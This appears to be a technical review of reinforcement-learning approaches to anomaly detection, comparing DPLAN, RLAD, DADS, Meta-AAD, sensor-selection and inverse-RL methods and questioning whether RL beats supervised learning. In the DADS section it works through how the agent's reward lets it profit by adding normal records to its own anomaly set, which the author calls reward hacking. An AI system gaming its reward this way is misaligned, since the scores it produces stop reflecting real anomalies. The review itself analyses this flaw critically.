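1. The agent receives one record and answers "normal" or "anomalous".
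2. It earns +1 for calling a labelled anomaly anomalous and 0 for calling an unlabelled record normal. The opposite answers each cost 1 point.
3. An isolation forest adds a bonus between 0 and 1, which is higher for more unusual records.
4. Half the time, the next record is a random labelled anomaly. Otherwise the program draws 1,000 unlabelled records and picks the one most similar to the current record if the agent answered "anomalous", or the least similar if it answered "normal".
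5. A neural network learns the Q-value (expected discounted reward) of each answer.

After training, the Q-value of "anomalous" serves as the anomaly score.

The agent receives the same bonus whichever answer it gives. For an unlabelled record with a bonus of 0.9, "normal" earns 0.9 and "anomalous" earns −0.1, so the immediate reward favours "normal" even if the record is a real anomaly. The bonus can still improve the ranking by giving unusual records higher scores than ordinary ones. Ignoring later rewards, this record would score −0.1, compared with 1.9 for a labelled anomaly with the same bonus and −0.9 for an ordinary record with a bonus of 0.1.

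Pang and Shen built 13 datasets from records of network attacks, thyroid disease, human movement and forest cover. Each had 60 labelled anomalies of a single kind, and 2% of the unlabelled training records were also anomalies. They measured AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are real as the alarm threshold falls. A random detector's AUC-PR roughly equals the share of anomalies in the data.

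DPLAN averaged 0.690. DevNet, a neural network that learns from the same labelled anomalies without reinforcement learning, averaged 0.641, and an isolation forest averaged 0.355. More labels made a bigger difference than the choice between DPLAN and DevNet. On the network data, DPLAN scored between 0.438 and 0.768 with one kind of attack labelled, and between 0.826 and 0.853 with more kinds labelled.

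Pang and Shen also removed parts of DPLAN to find out what each contributed. Averaging their AUC-PR results by type of data gives:

| Datasets | Full DPLAN | Without the bonus | Without the bonus, and with random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven on network attacks | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Six on other subjects | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.23 |

The bonus hardly mattered. The sampling rule made no difference on the network data but a huge one elsewhere.

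Random sampling removes the similarity rule, but it also makes labelled anomalies much rarer. If they make up 0.03% of the training data, an agent would see a labelled anomaly in about 6 of 20,000 steps instead of about 10,000. An ordinary classifier can also benefit from seeing anomalies more often if its designers oversample them. The test therefore can't separate the value of the agent's choices from the value of seeing enough anomalies.

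### Is this just supervised learning?

If the agent's answer has no effect on the next record, it has no effect on later rewards. The best policy is then to give the answer with the higher expected immediate reward, as a supervised classifier with suitable penalties does.

The objection applies almost exactly to the labelling part of a detector for time series by Wu and Ortiz (2021), in *RLAD*. Its agent reads a window of 25 measurements and decides whether the last one is anomalous. It earns 5 points for catching an anomaly and loses 5 for missing one. On a normal measurement, it earns 1 point for the correct answer and loses 1 for a false alarm. If p is the probability of an anomaly, then:

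expected reward for "anomalous" = 5p − (1 − p)

expected reward for "normal" = (1 − p) − 5p

Answering "anomalous" has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of an anomaly, is above 1/6. A classifier that estimated p and raised an alarm above that threshold would make the same decisions. The agent also counts future rewards, but its answer can't change the measurements, which are already recorded.

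Choosing which windows an expert should label is a sequential problem, but RLAD uses a fixed rule, picking the windows whose two Q-values are closest. It then copies the expert's labels to similar windows.

On three million measurements from internet companies, RLAD had an F1 score of 0.778 with labels for 0.1% of the data. The best unsupervised detector scored 0.177, and Deep SAD, a neural network that also uses some labels, scored 0.128. But Deep SAD was a very weak competitor here. On real traffic data from Yahoo, with 1% of the labels, RLAD scored 0.708 and Deep SAD scored 0.042, close to the score of about 0.035 that flagging every measurement would get.

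Wu and Ortiz didn't train the same network as an ordinary classifier on the same expert labels, so their experiment can't show whether reinforcement learning contributed anything. RLAD's reported precision and recall on the company data imply an F1 score of 0.852, not the reported 0.778, though averaging over separate time series might explain the gap.

The objection applies only partly to DPLAN, because its answers help determine the next record. But DPLAN had little opportunity to learn from this. A network of this type estimates later rewards with an older copy of itself, and DPLAN updates that copy only every 10,000 steps in a run of 20,000, so its Q-values can reflect rewards barely further ahead than the next record. Its answers also affect the next record only in training, since real bank transactions arrive in the same order however the detector labels them.

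### Letting labels change the training data

*Deep Anomaly Detection via Active Anomaly Search* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes DADS, a detector whose agent adds to its set of known anomalies during training. DADS gives each record a score from 0 to 1. Every unlabelled record has a counter, which rises by one when the record scores at least 0.7 and returns to zero when it scores less. Once the counter reaches a limit, DADS adds the record to the set for the rest of training. Because the network keeps changing between scores, a record is added only after several versions of the network have scored it at least 0.7.

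The rewards are:

- +1 for flagging a record in the anomaly set, and −1 for failing to flag it
- 5 times the isolation forest's score for adding a new record to the set
- +0.5 for calling a randomly drawn unlabelled record normal
- 0 in all other cases

This makes labelling a sequential problem, but it also lets the agent determine some of the labels it is scored against. Suppose the limit is three and a normal record has an isolation score of 0.4. Calling the record normal on three random draws earns 1.5 points. Flagging it three times earns 5 × 0.4 = 2 points, and then another point each time it comes up again. The agent can therefore earn more by filling the anomaly set with normal records, which would be reward hacking by the detector itself.

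Training may end before any one record comes up often enough for this to matter. Still, when Chen and colleagues raised the multiplier for new anomalies from 5 to 10, the average AUC-PR fell from 0.866 to 0.845, which they attribute to overly aggressive search.

In the main tests, DADS had the highest average AUC-PR in all four settings. In one setting, the training data had labels for 10% of the known anomalies, and 10% of the unlabelled records were anomalies. In that setting, DADS averaged 0.863 on five datasets with a single kind of anomaly, and DevNet averaged 0.782. On four datasets with several kinds of anomaly, only one of which was labelled, DADS averaged 0.877 and DevNet 0.727.

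Much of this lead comes from one source of thyroid records that appears in both groups. Without those records, the averages are 0.869 and 0.862 for the first group, and 0.927 and 0.889 for the second.

Chen and colleagues also reran DPLAN, and it averaged below a plain isolation forest in every setting. The rerun was harder for DPLAN than the original tests. To save time, they let it choose from 100 unlabelled records instead of 1,000, and it had far fewer labels. One of the datasets contains only 71 anomalies, so labelling 10% of them gives seven at most, compared with 60 in the original tests. Even so, DPLAN's original advantage depends on conditions that many users won't have.

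Neither DPLAN's tests nor the main tests of DADS in 2024 include a fully supervised method. The 2022 preprint on DADS, *Deep Anomaly Detection and Search via Reinforcement Learning*, compared an earlier version with XGBoost, a standard supervised method that combines many small decision trees. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Kinds of anomaly | Known anomalies labelled | Anomalies among unlabelled records | DADS | XGBoost |
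|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 0.932 | 0.934 |
| Several | 10% | 10% | 0.889 | 0.906 |
| One | 5% | 4% | 0.925 | 0.895 |
| Several | 5% | 4% | 0.886 | 0.877 |

DADS and XGBoost were about equal overall, with DADS ahead when labels were scarcer. On the thyroid records with several kinds of anomaly, XGBoost, an ordinary classifier, easily beat the earlier DADS in the setting with more labels, 0.949 to 0.759. DADS later had its biggest lead over DevNet on the same data. But DADS did better than XGBoost on most of the other datasets, and someone with very few labels may value that consistency.

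There is moderately good evidence that the search itself helps. Turning it off in the 2024 version made results worse on three of the four datasets with several kinds of anomaly. But choosing the next record by its similarity to the current one added little. Purely random draws lowered the average AUC-PR from 0.866 to 0.841, which is less than the usual variation between runs.

### Choosing what an analyst inspects

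Suppose a technician at the warehouse has time to inspect four more robot trips. Some trips are unlike any others, and each has a 50% chance of revealing a fault. Another eight trips are nearly identical to each other, with a 40% chance that all are faulty and a 60% chance that none is.

If the technician always inspects the trip most likely to be faulty, the expected number of faults found is 4 × 0.5 = 2. It is better to start with one of the eight similar trips. If it is faulty, the technician inspects three more like it and finds four faults in all. If it is sound, the technician moves on to three of the unusual trips and finds 1.5 on average:

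0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.5

The best trip to inspect first is therefore not the one most likely to be faulty. Supervised learning can estimate each trip's probability of being faulty, but it doesn't by itself account for what inspecting one trip reveals about others.

Zha, Lai and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-AAD*, trained a policy to make such choices. The policy describes every record with the same six numbers:

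- its anomaly score from an isolation forest
- its smallest and average distance from the confirmed anomalies
- whether any of its nearest neighbours is a confirmed anomaly
- its smallest and average distance from the records confirmed as normal

Five of the six can change whenever the analyst gives a verdict. They also mean the same thing in any dataset, so a policy trained on medical records can be used on satellite images without retraining.

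Training uses labeled datasets. The policy receives the records one at a time, in random order, and either queries or skips each one. The reward is 1 for querying an anomalous record, −0.1 for querying a normal one, and 0 for skipping. When deployed, the policy evaluates all the records at once and sends the analyst the one it is most likely to query.

Zha and colleagues trained the policy on 12 datasets and tested it on 12 others, then swapped the two groups. They ranked five methods by the number of anomalies found, with 1 as the best rank:

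| Queries | Meta-AAD | Isolation forest with feedback | Isolation forest without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.06 | 2.21 | 4.19 |
| 60 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 4.17 |
| 100 | 1.38 | 2.71 | 4.38 |

Using the analyst's answers at all made the biggest difference. Meta-AAD's lead over the best alternative was small after 20 queries and became statistically significant only at 80. Ranks also don't show the size of a lead. Meta-AAD found over 25% more anomalies than the best alternative on two datasets, but the methods performed similarly on many others.

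Zha and colleagues suggest that Meta-AAD improves with more queries because it plans for the long term. Its discount factor of 0.6 makes this doubtful. The discount applies to every record in the training stream, including those the policy skips. If 5% of records are anomalous, the discounted value of finding every later anomaly is:

0.05 × (0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + …) = 0.075 points

That is less than the 0.1 points lost by querying one normal record, so training gives the policy little incentive to query records for information. The incentive is stronger in datasets with more anomalies, and a few of the 24 contain over 30% anomalies.

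Some planning seems to help, because the policy found fewer anomalies when the discount factor was close to 0 or 1. With a discount factor of 0, the method is much like a supervised classifier that uses the same six numbers, so this comparison tests the objection fairly directly. Much of Meta-AAD's advantage may still come from its 12 labelled training datasets, which the rival methods didn't use.

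### Choosing which sensor to read

A monitoring system may also have to choose which sensor to read. *Deep Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2019) simulates three independent processes with a 20%, 30% and 10% chance of being abnormal. Any number can be abnormal at once, so there are eight possible combinations. The agent can read one sensor per step, and a sensor sometimes reports the opposite of the truth.

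Suppose each sensor is wrong 10% of the time. At the start, the probability that all three processes are normal is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 50%. A "normal" reading from the second sensor raises it to 69%, but the same reading from the third raises it only to 55%, because the third process was already 90% likely to be normal. Each reading changes the agent's belief, though not the processes themselves, and therefore changes which sensor is best to read next.

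The agent's network receives the probabilities of the eight combinations and picks a sensor. Its reward is the gain in confidence divided by the number of readings so far, which favours quick decisions. The agent stops when the probability of one combination passes a set limit.

Zhong and colleagues compared the agent with the Chernoff test, a 1959 procedure for choosing experiments one after another. The agent needed far fewer readings. It also made fewer wrong decisions when the limit was at least 75%, but more when the limit was lower.

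The Chernoff test was at a disadvantage because it assumes that every sensor can distinguish all the combinations, and the first sensor can't tell whether the second process is abnormal too. With only eight combinations, a program could calculate which reading should reduce uncertainty most, without any training. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the agent against such a rule. Learning would be more useful in a large system where that calculation takes too long. But 20 processes have over a million combinations, so the network could no longer take a separate probability for each as input.

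### Inferring the goal behind behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. In a common version, the probability of a trajectory τ rises with its total inferred reward R(τ):

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ))

Suppose forklift drivers take short routes but avoid an aisle where people walk. The method might infer a reward of −1 per minute of driving and −5 per trip through that aisle. A four-minute trip to a newly installed shelf then has a total reward of −4, like many ordinary trips. A three-minute trip through the aisle totals −8, which makes it about 55 times less probable than the trip to the shelf. A detector that looked only for unfamiliar places would probably flag the new shelf, although the driver's goal hasn't changed.

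*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Oh and Iyengar, applies this approach to sequences of actions. In later papers, Pang and Shen describe the method as unsupervised, while Wu and Ortiz claim that it needs fully labelled data. Both descriptions are understandable, because inferring a reward requires no examples of anomalies, but somebody has to know that the recorded behaviour was mostly normal.

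Pang and Shen also object that the approach applies only where someone makes a sequence of decisions. A table of thyroid measurements contains no actions, so it gives no evidence of anyone's goal. This is no drawback for forklift drivers or robots. The objection that labelling is really supervised learning doesn't apply to them either, because the method has to explain actions by their later consequences, which a classifier of single records doesn't do.

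A bigger difficulty is that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If no recorded driver ever had a reason to cross the loading dock, we can't tell from the records whether drivers would avoid it. Like other detectors fitted to an agent's own record, the method would treat the scanner robot's shuttling as normal. But a person who read the inferred reward might notice that it is given for scans and not deliveries, which an ordinary anomaly score wouldn't reveal.

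### Training a language model to find anomalies

More recent work uses language models as detectors. Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomaMind*, built a system that finds anomalous intervals in time series such as a website's traffic. It divides the work between four roles:

1. A locator looks at a graph of the data and proposes suspicious intervals.
2. An investigator measures those intervals with numerical tools. If it finds a sharp drop, for instance, it may check next how long the drop lasted.
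3. A detector reads the evidence and writes down where each anomaly starts and ends.
4. An evaluator reviews the answer and can request another round.

Tao and colleagues train only the detector and use general-purpose language models, unchanged, for the other roles. They train the detector first to imitate example answers and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards calculated from the known anomalies.

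Reinforcement learning plausibly has an advantage over imitation even if each answer is a separate case. Suppose an anomaly lasts from step 1,040 to step 1,990. An answer that puts the start at 1,041 is almost perfect, while one that puts it at 1,940 misses most of the anomaly. Each has one wrong digit, so training by imitation may penalise them about equally. A reward based on overlap with the true interval would be much higher for the first answer.

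Tao and colleagues describe the system's performance on four benchmarks as competitive, with effects that vary between datasets and a trade-off between accuracy and computation. The design trains only the detector, and the evidence stays fixed while training compares the detector's possible answers. The investigator is an obvious candidate for reinforcement learning too, because its choices are sequential and each measurement affects what is worth measuring next.
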